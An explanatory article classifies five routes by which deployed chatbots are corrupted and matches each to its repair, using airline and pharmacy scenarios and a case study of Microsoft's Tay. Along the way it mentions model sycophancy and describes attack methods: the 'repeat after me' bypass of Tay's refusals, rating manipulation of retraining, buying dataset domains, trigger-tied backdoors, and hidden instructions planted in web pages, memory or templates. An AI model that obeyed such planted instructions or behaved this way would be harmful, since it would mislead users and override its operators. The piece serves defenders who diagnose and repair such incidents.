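# How deployed AI systems are corrupted: five routes and the safeguards that fit them

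## What counts as corrupting a deployed AI system?

Behavioral corruption is a change that makes a deployed AI system depart from the behavior its operator intended and tested. Most such systems are chatbots and assistants built on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After release, a system that passed its company's tests may start insulting people, treating one group worse than another, agreeing with whatever users tell it, or repeating falsehoods. The best-known case is Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was posting racist abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

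A deployed system has a developer, which trains the model, and an operator, which runs the system for users and sets its instructions. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT, but an airline or a bank usually rents a model that another company trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that separate organizations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. As a result, there is often no single party that can see everything that went into an answer.

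### From question to answer

Suppose an airline runs an assistant on its website, and a passenger asks whether a small dog can travel in the cabin to Lisbon.

The model itself consists of weights, usually billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to any input. Answering the passenger does not change them, so on its own the model carries nothing over from one conversation to another. The software has to supply anything specific to this airline or this passenger in the context, which is all the text the model is given for one answer.

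The system prompt normally goes in first. It holds the operator's standing instructions, such as to be courteous, discuss only travel, and never promise a refund. These instructions can be oddly specific. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced a line from the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception only where the creature is plainly relevant. Outsiders should not be able to edit the system prompt.

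The conversation comes next, including the passenger's question and everything the passenger and the system wrote before it. It can contain any outside text, because a user can type or paste anything.

The software may then fetch documents or web pages and place them in the context before the model answers, a step called retrieval. For the dog question, it might fetch the airline's own pet policy and a page on Portuguese entry rules from a site the airline doesn't know. Anyone who can edit that page can get text into the model's context. Vassilev and colleagues call this ability "resource control" and list it separately from the ability to send the model queries. The distinction matters because someone can plant text on a web page without ever opening the assistant.

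Some systems also have persistent memory, notes about a user or task that the system stores and reads in later sessions. If the passenger mentioned a dachshund last month, the system may add a note about it to the context now. The notes come from earlier conversations and documents, so outside text in either can return weeks later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers systems that take actions as well as answer questions, describes an attack that needed only ordinary queries. The queries led the system to store malicious records, which it later retrieved while serving another user.

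All of this reaches the model as one run of text. The software can label the pieces, but data and instructions share a channel, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the flaw beneath many attacks on these applications. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that natural language serves as data, instruction, policy and evidence at once, and that delimiters help but don't fully separate these roles. On the Portuguese page, a sentence about rabies certificates and a sentence telling the assistant to disregard the airline's rules arrive in the same form. The model computes its answer from its weights and the whole context.

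The passenger reads the answer and clicks a thumbs-down button. In many systems the click ends up in a usage report. In others it goes into a feedback loop that retrains the model, a practice known as online learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes such a loop at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from people using the current model and converts their reactions into reward signals, scores that make some responses more likely and others less so. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs its tests and, if the results are good, releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). The cycle takes about five hours. In such a loop, one user's behavior can affect the answers other users get.

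### Where the weights come from

Training happens in stages, and each stage gives outsiders a different kind of opening.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the weights so that the actual next word becomes a little more probable. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, describes the result as the recognition of patterns in text. Even the small model described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), built mainly for Tamil, was pretrained on 50 billion tokens over 95,368 steps. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Nobody can read that much text, and developers scrape a good deal of it from public websites.

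Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* explains that a model fresh from pretraining can be difficult to use and can produce harmful text, so developers train it on examples of the behavior they want. For a chatbot, the examples are conversations. Agaram's developers scored the model only on the assistant's side of each conversation, so that it would learn to write replies rather than predict what users say. In the part of the data they generated, they had other models, mostly Gemma-4-31B, write the replies, so Agaram could pick up those models' habits. After release, anyone who holds the weights or has access to a fine-tuning service the developer sells can continue fine-tuning the model. The airline might do so with its own customer-service transcripts.

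Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developer presents a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Their relative weighting shapes the model's behavior, so a developer can shift its character just by adding one reasonable-looking signal.

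Actual training pipelines have more stages than these. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the model's developers published checkpoints from each. Most developers publish far less. All the stages adjust the same weights, and the final weights don't record which stage produced a given behavior.

### Corrupted compared with what?

Judging whether an AI system has been corrupted requires a baseline for how it should behave, and some developers now publish one. OpenAI's is a long document called the Model Spec. OpenAI says it publishes the document partly because a clear target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Anthropic has a counterpart for its Claude models.

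Intention alone is a poor baseline, because both companies concede that their models can fall short of it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document. OpenAI gives several reasons for its own shortfall. Training may lag behind a revision of the spec or teach something unintended, and it can never cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. A system that never met the standard has not been corrupted away from it, which is why the definition also requires testing. There has to be some evidence, from test results or from the record of an earlier version, that the system used to behave as intended in the respect now at issue.

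Ordinary errors fall outside the definition. If the airline's assistant misstates the weight limit for a dog carrier about as often as it did in testing, its behavior hasn't changed. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy also excludes inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. A single wrong answer is weak evidence for or against corruption. A jump in the error rate is stronger evidence of corruption, as is a pattern of errors, such as repeating the same false claim about the same rival airline.

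A flaw present at release is not corruption either. An assistant that was curt from its first day with passengers who had foreign names has a serious defect that the testers missed, but no later influence caused it. A backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, is harder to classify. Someone who plants a backdoor in training data does so before release, so that defect is also present on the first day. It still counts as corruption because the good behavior that the operator tested is real on ordinary inputs, and the trigger makes the system depart from it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang draw a related distinction between passive contamination, such as outdated facts or biased sources that a developer includes by accident, and active poisoning with text that an attacker chose in order to induce a later behavior. If planted data made a model slightly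 biased on every input, only the history of the data could distinguish the result from an ordinary release flaw.

Harmful or offensive output does not count as corruption when the system was designed to give it. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, even though a default policy tells the model not to be abusive. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone is therefore weak evidence of corruption without the request that came before it. Similarly, a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get one, and the Spec's example of a violation is a reply that dwells on whether the venture is ethical. People may reasonably object to these design choices, but the system is doing what its developer intended.

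Whether a system has been corrupted is judged by what its operator intended. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, counts as corruption even though it gives the user what they wanted, because the operator had ruled out that output.

The definition does not require an attacker, although much of the research comes from computer security and assumes one. OpenAI meant the changes behind its April 2025 GPT-4o update as improvements, but the update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes a growing habit of goblin metaphors to small incentives in training. Customers can also do similar damage without meaning to. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that benign fine-tuning for a specialist field can erode a model's safety behavior, because the training rewards completing the task and does nothing to preserve the model's limits. For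 example, an airline that fine-tunes an assistant on thousands of transcripts in which customers get what they ask for may end up with one that refuses less than it should.

### The five routes

A route is the path by which the corrupting influence enters the system. Five of them account for most of the research and the well-known incidents:

- In learning from users after release, the company keeps updating the weights from users' messages, ratings or actions, and bad behavior comes in with the updates.
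- In adversarial prompting, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to break its rules while the weights stay as they were.
- In fine-tuning by third parties, someone other than the developer trains the finished model further and removes a safeguard or adds a harmful habit, deliberately or otherwise.
- In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data so that the model learns behavior its developer did not intend.
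- In retrieval contamination, someone plants text where the system will fetch it, and that text corrupts the answer by way of the context.

The vocabulary in the literature is less tidy. *A Survey on Agentic Security* uses "poisoning" both for corrupting a model in training and for corrupting the memory or documents it draws on when it answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang complain that one word is insufficient because what is poisoned differs from case to case. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) instead sorts attacks by phase, separating tampering with pretraining or fine-tuning data from attacks on the live, trained model. That division is more useful for repair because it shows whether the weights themselves are corrupted.

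The list is not exhaustive. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count among their attackers insiders who have privileged access to prompts, data stores and deployment settings. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the system prompt for one of its Grok chatbot's incidents in 2025.

### One sentence, several repairs

Now suppose the airline's assistant tells the passenger with the dog that people from the passenger's country are thieves. The airline has a transcript of the conversation, but several different faults could have produced it.

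The assistant may have been learning from its users, some of whom taught it the slur. In that case the weights are corrupted, any passenger might get the same treatment, and the airline needs to roll back to a checkpoint from before the bad updates. If the sentence came from the Portuguese web page, the weights are fine and the airline has to block the page. A note stored in the passenger's memory file could produce the same words for that passenger in every session until someone deletes it. Or the passenger may have written an elaborate prompt to get the insult and posted the result online. Then there is no damaged part to restore, though the airline may want a model that resists such prompts better.

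Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the fix for an incident may lie in the prompts, the retrieval filters, the memory entries, the model version or the data sources, and that some incidents call for quarantining memories while others call for retraining. The wrong fix wastes time and can leave the problem in place. If the airline rolls back the model but the web page stays up, the next passenger who asks about dogs and Lisbon can get the same insult from the older model.

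## What separates one route from another?

The five routes differ in what they change, who can make the change, how long the effect lasts, whom it reaches, how soon it appears, whether it needs a trigger, and how to undo it. The entries below describe the typical case of each route.

| | Learning from users | Adversarial prompting | Third-party fine-tuning | Data poisoning | Retrieval contamination |
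|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | The context of one conversation | The weights of one copy of the model | The training data, and through it the weights | A page or data store, and through it the context |
| Who can change it | Users whose messages, ratings or actions feed training | The user in that conversation | Anyone who holds the weights or can use a fine-tuning service | Anyone whose text ends up in the training data | Anyone who can edit something the system fetches |
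| How long it lasts | Until a rollback, or until later updates train it away | Until the conversation ends | As long as someone runs that copy | As long as the model is in use, and sometimes in models built from it | As long as the system can still fetch the text |
| Whom it reaches | Every user of the updated model | That user | Users of that copy | Users of every product built on the model | Users whose questions bring up the text |
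| Delay | One update cycle, from hours to weeks | Seconds | One training run, often hours or days | Usually months | Minutes to weeks, depending on when the system picks up the text |
| Trigger | Not needed | The prompt itself | Optional | Optional | A question that brings up the text |
| How to undo it | Restore an earlier checkpoint and discard the bad feedback | Start a new conversation | Go back to the original model | Retrain without the planted data, or replace the model | Delete or block the text, including stored copies |

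The comparison of access draws mostly on Vassilev and colleagues, who sort attackers by what they control. Adversarial prompting requires only query access, and retrieval contamination requires only resource control. Data poisoning requires training data control, the ability to add or modify training examples. Fine-tuning requires model control, the ability to modify the weights. Their list has no separate capability for learning from users. This route needs its own column because an online-learning loop gives everyone with query access a little training data control as well.

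### One false claim, five ways in

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on a rented model, and the assistant falsely tells a customer that a herbal capsule can replace blood pressure tablets. A customer who believes this could end up in hospital.

If the pharmacy retrains the model every night on customers' ratings, the capsule's sellers can plant the claim through the chat window. They ask about blood pressure repeatedly, vote up the answers that favor the capsule and vote down the rest. If enough of these votes reach the training data, the model starts giving the claim to customers who have never heard of the capsule. The pharmacy can restore last week's checkpoint, but it also has to throw out the sellers' votes, or the next night's training may bring the claim back.

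A customer can also get an undamaged assistant to make the claim, perhaps by asking it to play a wellness guru who distrusts doctors. This doesn't change anyone else's answers or carry over to a new conversation. A screenshot may still reach a million people, and rolling back the model wouldn't stop it from spreading.

Or perhaps nobody meant any harm, and the pharmacy had a contractor fine-tune the model on its product catalog, which included the capsule maker's sales copy. Any customer of this pharmacy might now get the claim, while a rival chain that rents the same base model is unaffected. Deleting the catalog page doesn't help, because the training has already changed the weights. The pharmacy has to go back to the original model or repeat the fine-tuning without the sales copy.

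The capsule maker could also target the data used to train the model. Some public training datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. If a developer then trains on the planted articles, the claim could turn up months later in the pharmacy's assistant, its rival's assistant and every other product built on the model. The maker might tie the claim to a trigger, such as the capsule's brand name, so that ordinary tests of blood pressure advice don't reveal it. Taking the articles down at that point would not fix the model. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems, poisoned behavior can persist after the data is no longer accessible. Further training may not remove it either. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived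 both customers' fine-tuning and additional safety training. The pharmacy can switch models or wait for the developer to retrain.

One of those articles could affect answers within a day if the assistant searches the web before it answers. The claim may then reach customers whose questions bring up the article, as well as users of any other assistant that fetches it. The problem ends when the site removes the article or the pharmacy blocks it, provided no copy remains in the assistant's document store. A single article can therefore corrupt answers by two routes, and deleting it fixes only one of them.

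### What the existing schemes catch and miss

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that generate text or images, they name four goals: disrupting the service, making it misperform, extracting private information, and getting around limits on its use. Knowing the attacker's goal helps in judging how serious an attack is and whom it harms. An indirect prompt injection, for example, often harms the person using the assistant, while a person who jailbreaks an assistant usually gets the output they requested.

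However, an attacker's goal is a poor guide to the repair needed. The sellers' votes, the poisoned dataset and the planted web page are all meant to make the assistant perform badly, but they need three different repairs. The taxonomy counts the guru role-play as misuse, and it leaves out the contractor's careless fine-tuning because that wasn't an attack.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort by location instead, using eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. They therefore object to the word "poisoning", which can refer to pretraining data, alignment data, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, memory, test sets or monitoring logs. "Prompt injection" is no more precise, since the harmful text can come from the user, a retrieved page, a stored note or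 a tool's output. An operator can't tell from either term what to fix. Their scheme also covers tampered model files and missing rollback procedures, which are not among the five routes. However, a single stage can combine cases that need different repairs, as the retrieval and memory stage does.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, organizes its ATLAS framework around the course of an attacker's campaign. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance, initial access and persistence, and many more techniques. Some of the techniques are narrow and differ only in the point of entry. One covers documents planted where a retrieval system will index them, and another, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, covers documents planted where an agent's tools will pick them up. That difference can matter in a cleanup, since an index may keep a copy after the original is gone. The entry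 on jailbreaks, by contrast, is too broad. It includes both prompts and changes to a model's weights, so a team that files an incident there still doesn't know whether to close a conversation or replace a model.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit, published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The list ranks risks, with prompt injection first, rather than separating them by cause. The fifth entry, data and model poisoning, now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the security company Invicti. Two of the five routes therefore share a heading. Memory poisoning appears on a separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* notes.

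OWASP's 2026 ranking is weak evidence of how often each route occurs. It is the first edition in which OWASP checked practitioners' votes against actual incidents. OWASP drew 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave incidents a quarter of the weight in the ranking. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection were rarer than practitioners fear. Vulnerability databases are also unlikely to record cases in which a customer talked a chatbot into something.

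Accidental corruption is the largest gap. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude it, and the ATLAS techniques describe what adversaries may do. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* explicitly classifies a failure as a safety problem, not a security one, if no attacker has corrupted the pipeline. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang partly cover accidents. They count weaknesses triggered by accident as vulnerabilities and list stale documents among the weaknesses of retrieval, but their table of who might cause trouble contains only attackers.

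OWASP comes closest to covering accidents. Its prompt injection entry includes input from legitimate users, and its misinformation entry includes hallucinations (fluent text the model made up), ambiguous prompts and biased data. According to Invicti, practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. This is some evidence that security teams underrate failures that involve no attacker. But misinformation is a symptom, so the category would include the false claim about the capsule however it got in.

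Sorting by route avoids this problem because the contractor's mistake and sabotage of the same fine-tuning data change the same weights and need the same first repair. Motive still matters afterwards, since a saboteur may try again.

### Cases on the boundary

The planted article might contain no health claim, only a line telling AI assistants to recommend the capsule. This is indirect prompt injection, and it resembles a jailbreak in that the line overrides the operator's instructions. It is still a form of retrieval contamination because, as with a false health claim, the same people can write to the page and deleting the text removes it. MITRE's entry on poisoned retrieval also covers both false information and hidden instructions. Vassilev and colleagues group the two as well, but they classify poisoned knowledge bases as indirect prompt injection. The difference between false claims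 and instructions matters for defense, since a filter that looks for commands will miss a plain false statement.

Persistent memory can prolong the effects of text that arrives through a user's prompt or a web page. If either leads the assistant to save a note that the capsule replaces medication, the effect continues after the conversation ends or the page is blocked. The route is still the one by which the text first arrived, but the repair now includes deleting the note. MITRE has a separate technique for memory and ongoing chat threads. When several people share a thread with an assistant, such as in a Slack channel, one person's malicious message can influence its later replies to the others.

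User ratings are the hardest case to place. MITRE treats manipulated feedback as training data poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues include attacks on the human feedback that developers use in reinforcement learning. Both classifications are reasonable, since a rating that feeds training is training data. Learning from users is kept separate here for a practical reason: a company that updates a model already in service can return within hours to an earlier checkpoint of the same model with a record of good behavior. When a developer trains a new model on a year of saved conversations, there may be no clean version of that model to return to, and the case belongs with data poisoning. A company that retrains every few months falls between the two.

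Changes the operator intends fall outside all five routes. If the pharmacy itself adds a promotion for the capsule to the system prompt, that is bad policy but not corruption. An employee's unauthorized edit is corruption, as in the Grok incident, and so is an authorized edit with an effect nobody wanted. Either kind of corrupting edit can reach every user at once, and restoring the old prompt undoes it.

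MITRE added a less visible variant in July 2026. Some model files include the template that assembles the context, and an attacker can hide instructions in that template without changing the weights. An operator that checks its own system prompt and compares the weights with the originals would find nothing wrong. To remove the hidden instructions, the operator has to replace the file.

### Attacks that combine routes

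Real attacks often use several routes, which is a fair objection to sorting them at all. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang deliberately avoid treating attack names as mutually exclusive. In one of their examples, an attacker uses unusual characters to hide an instruction in a poisoned document. The assistant retrieves the document, leaks its system prompt and then calls a tool that has more privileges than it needs. Calling that incident "poisoning" leaves out the disguised instruction, the leak and the tool call.

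Some combinations also reach further and last longer than the estimates suggest. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email with instructions for the assistant reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. Each step is ordinary retrieval contamination, but the text spreads to new inboxes, and deleting the first email doesn't stop it.

The objection holds against labeling a whole incident with one route. It is much weaker if a route describes a single step, because at each step something still changed and there is a way to reverse it.

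Suppose the pharmacy's assistant fetches the planted article, and a hidden line gets it to save a note that this customer prefers the capsule to tablets. The customer likes the resulting advice and votes it up, and the nightly training makes the same advice more likely for everyone. The claim is now in a web page, a memory file and the weights. If the pharmacy only blocks the page, the assistant will keep repeating the claim because of the note and the weights. If it only restores an old checkpoint, the page and the note can lead to more of the same advice and new votes for it, and the claim may be back in the weights within days. The pharmacy should pause the training, block the page, delete the note and discard the votes, and only then restore the checkpoint.

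## Did users teach Microsoft's Tay to be abusive?

The public evidence that Tay learned abuse from its users is weaker than its status as the standard example of this problem suggests. Users dictated many of the worst tweets word for word, so Tay didn't need to learn anything to produce them. A few others still have no settled explanation.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps, with the persona of a 19-year-old American. Kati London, who led its development, told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets," but wouldn't explain how. Before the public wrote to Tay, Microsoft had already shaped its behavior with young people's online chatter and lines from improvisational comedians.

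Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published the most detailed timeline on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 that morning, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, opened a thread about Tay and began baiting the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

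By evening Tay had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and called for genocide. It signed off just after midnight, about 16 hours after launch. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported more than 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute.

Microsoft's account of the cause shifted over the next two days. It first attributed the tweets to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later statement quoted by DW, it blamed a coordinated effort to "abuse Tay's commenting skills", a phrase that would fit a copying command as well as it fits learning. Its March 25 apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft admitted a critical oversight but did not say what the vulnerability was.

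Tay came back briefly on March 30. According to Fortune (2016), it got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft made the account private and said it had put the bot online by accident during testing.

### Learning, dictation or leftover rules

The view that Tay learned abuse from its users became the standard account. MIT Technology Review (2016) described Tay as a system designed to record users' text, slice it up and reassemble it in replies and tweets. GeekWire reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in a 2019 book that Twitter "pranksters" had trained Tay to be racist. PromptRiskDB's catalog entry *Tay Poisoning* also states that users' abusive tweets eventually led Tay to generate similar ones.

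These accounts show that Microsoft intended Tay to learn from conversations, but not that the abuse came from learning within those 16 hours. Better evidence would be a phrase that one user fed to Tay and that Tay later used, unprompted, with someone else. Thomas originally wrote that dictated text had entered Tay's language system and become reusable in this way. He then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. Their absence doesn't rule out learning, since Microsoft was deleting tweets at the time, but it does count against the idea that learning was the main cause.

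Tay's inconsistency doesn't show that it learned from users, though it is also sometimes cited as evidence of learning. A program that recombines many people's sentences would contradict itself wherever it got them. The Verge noted that Tay called feminism a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". It praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero, then complained that Jenner "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?", and nobody had asked it to repeat either remark. People had been arguing online about Jenner's award since late 2015, so the complaint could easily have come from text that Microsoft collected before launch.

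The evidence for dictation is more direct, because the command appears in the threads. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, examined tens of thousands of tweets for flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) and concluded that dictation almost always caused the offensive ones. Users would give the command, supply the slur, and then circulate a screenshot of only Tay's reply. Ottenheimer published no count, and the sample of threads in the post was not random, but The Verge's reporter also found that many of the nastiest tweets were copied from users. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) made a weaker claim, attributing "some - but not all" of the offensive comments to requests to repeat them. Thomas objected that the article's pictures seemed to come from trolls' own posts, which could have left the command out.

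BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but the same user then succeeded with the command "repeat after me". Tay's ordinary replies still had some protection at that point, and the command bypassed it. BuzzFeed News concluded that the "repeat after me" game had taught Tay hate speech, although in the examples it describes, users dictated words for Tay to repeat.

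This is much closer to adversarial prompting than to learning from users. The command immediately affected one reply, and there is no sign that it changed how Tay answered anyone else. It still did a great deal of damage because the reply was a public tweet from Microsoft's account.

Thomas's third explanation, in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), was that the command came from an old rule Microsoft had failed to remove before launch. He inferred that Microsoft had built part of Tay on ALICE or something similar. ALICE is a free chatbot whose rules pair a pattern in the user's message with a scripted reply, and a 2001 version of its rules included entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

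Tay probably had scripted rules. It gave several users nearly identical replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and had safe, canned answers on some other sensitive subjects. The evidence linking Tay to ALICE is much weaker. When Thomas tried the standard version of ALICE, "repeat this" produced a copy, but "repeat after me", the command that worked on Tay, produced only an ellipsis. In the 2001 rules, the reply to that command was a complaint about word games. If Tay used ALICE's rules, somebody would have had to change this one. Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code. Ottenheimer's description of this work as "scientific proof" is far too strong.

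Microsoft may instead have included the command on purpose. BuzzFeed News treated it as one of Tay's games, along with a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, which users tried on a picture of Hitler. If the command was deliberate, the mistake was in the design, and checking for leftover code would not have caught it.

### The reply about Ricky Gervais

In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

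Reporters called this reply unprompted. Nobody dictated it, but it answered a question that mentioned Gervais and atheism. Tay added the references to Hitler and totalitarianism. Thomas checked a cached copy of the thread and agreed that the copying command had not produced the reply. Ottenheimer dismissed it as an illogical sequence from "an invested attack", but even if an attacker asked the question, that would not explain what Tay said in response.

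The reply therefore shows that dictation doesn't explain everything, but it is much weaker evidence that users had taught Tay about Hitler. Thomas thought the reply looked like a typical machine-generated sentence, with associations from a large body of text fitted into a standard pattern. Tay could have had that text before launch. A BuzzFeed News reporter with early access asked Tay whether it would kill baby Hitler, and it answered, "Of course". Tay could therefore talk about Hitler before Twitter's trolls arrived, though this doesn't show where the Gervais sentence came from.

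Tay also gave a more coherent and more disturbing answer when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, replying that it "was made up". Tay might have picked this up that afternoon, taken it from older web text, or used a stock phrase that happened to fit the question. A screenshot would look the same in all three cases.

### What the logs would settle, and what to fix

Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* called it unclear how much Tay had "learned" from hateful users. It remains unclear because outsiders have only the tweets. Microsoft's logs might show which part of the software produced each reply and whether that part had changed since the morning of March 23. The most useful test would be to ask the launch version the Gervais question many times. If it mentioned Hitler about as often as Tay did that evening, the day's users hadn't taught Tay the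 association. If only the evening version mentioned him, they probably had, and the stored messages might identify which users were responsible.

The right repair depends on what made Tay abusive. If users' messages had changed Tay, Microsoft should have restored the launch version and discarded the day's messages. If the copying command was to blame, Microsoft would have needed to remove it, because the launch version had the same command and the instructions for using it were on 4chan. If that command was one of several leftover rules, Microsoft would have needed to check them all, or users might have switched to another, such as "repeat this". And if the Gervais reply came from text collected before launch, Microsoft would have had to clean that text and rebuild the bot.

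MIT Technology Review listed several fixes people suggested at the time. Stopping Tay learning from a single user, or tweeting newly learned material, would have helped only if learning caused the offensive tweets. A list of forbidden terms or a human moderator could stop an offensive tweet whatever its cause. But a list of slurs would have missed the Gervais reply, which contains none, and moderators could hardly have kept up with 100 tweets a minute.

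How to assign responsibility depends less on the mechanism. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that software that changes itself in response to its users always has this kind of vulnerability. Its developers can't be confident how it will behave, so they have a greater duty of care than developers of ordinary software. They should control what the software first learns from, disclose what they don't know about it, and test it for longer before exposing the public to it. The paper also calls for regulation, including something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people.

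Miller and colleagues assume that Tay's learning caused the failure. If a copying command caused most of the damage, much of the case was an ordinary software defect that Microsoft could have found by typing the three-word command, which arguably makes the company look worse. Miller and colleagues' practical advice is sound either way, particularly that staff should have watched the bot closely for its first 24 hours. Microsoft had some grounds for confidence because it had released similar bots in China and Japan without comparable trouble, according to BuzzFeed News, but those users were a poor guide to what 4chan users would do.

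### Other chatbots that turned offensive

Users can gradually corrupt a chatbot. Thomas quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News whose small chatbot "went casually racist about a day or two after activating it". The developer read the logs and traced the bot's anti-Asian racism to one vitriolic user. Over the following months the bot learned other words and the racism became less frequent, though it never quite stopped. This is an anonymous anecdote about a hobby project, but it links a particular user's messages to the bot's later behavior, and nobody has published such a link for Tay.

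Microsoft released its next English-language chatbot, Zo, in December 2016. GeekWire reports that Microsoft programmed it to avoid politics, race and religion, but in 2017 it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was very violent. A block on certain subjects can fail when the bot brings up the subject itself. There was no known campaign to teach Zo this opinion, so the most likely explanation is that it was released with a gap in its filter and something in its training text that led to the remark.

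The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is often compared with Tay, but its replies came from a different source. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Luda in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew the bot about three weeks later, after Luda had expressed hatred of lesbians, among other things. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from about 600,000 users of its other apps. Luda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service.

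The prejudice was therefore probably in the database at launch. Some users deliberately provoked Luda, which is adversarial prompting, and their questions helped determine which sentences came out, but they didn't need to teach it anything. The people who wrote the messages in the database were talking to friends and partners and had no idea that a chatbot would reuse them, so this wasn't data poisoning either. Going back to the launch version would have restored the same sentences, so Scatter Lab had to replace the data.

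Meta's BlenderBot 3 is the easiest to mistake for another Tay, because Meta advertised it as a chatbot that would improve through conversation. Meta opened it to the US public in August 2022, and within days it had told users that Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Meta reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate.

However, Meta was collecting conversations and feedback to train later versions, which is closer to modern training on user feedback than to the instant learning people attributed to Tay. The public's messages that weekend had not yet changed the model's weights, so the offensive replies must have come from the text Meta had trained it on, the user's own prompts, or the web pages it searched before answering. The claim about Trump could simply have come from an old news article. That would be a retrieval error,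 but it would count as retrieval contamination only if someone had planted the page.

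## What happens when a deployed model keeps learning from its users?

Many companies now learn from users roughly as Meta planned to with BlenderBot. They pool each user's reactions with those of many others, and any effect appears in the next version of the model, which everyone gets.

### How a reaction becomes a new model

Users sometimes react by clicking a thumbs-down button, but most reactions are less deliberate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 real chatbot conversations by hand and found that, in the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, usually a complaint or a rephrased request. A coding assistant can also log whether the programmer kept its code.

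Software converts each user reaction into a reward, say +1 for code the programmer keeps and −1 for an annoyed reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Because the same weights produce every answer, this can also change how the model answers very different questions. Users then react to the updated model, and those reactions are used in the next round of training.

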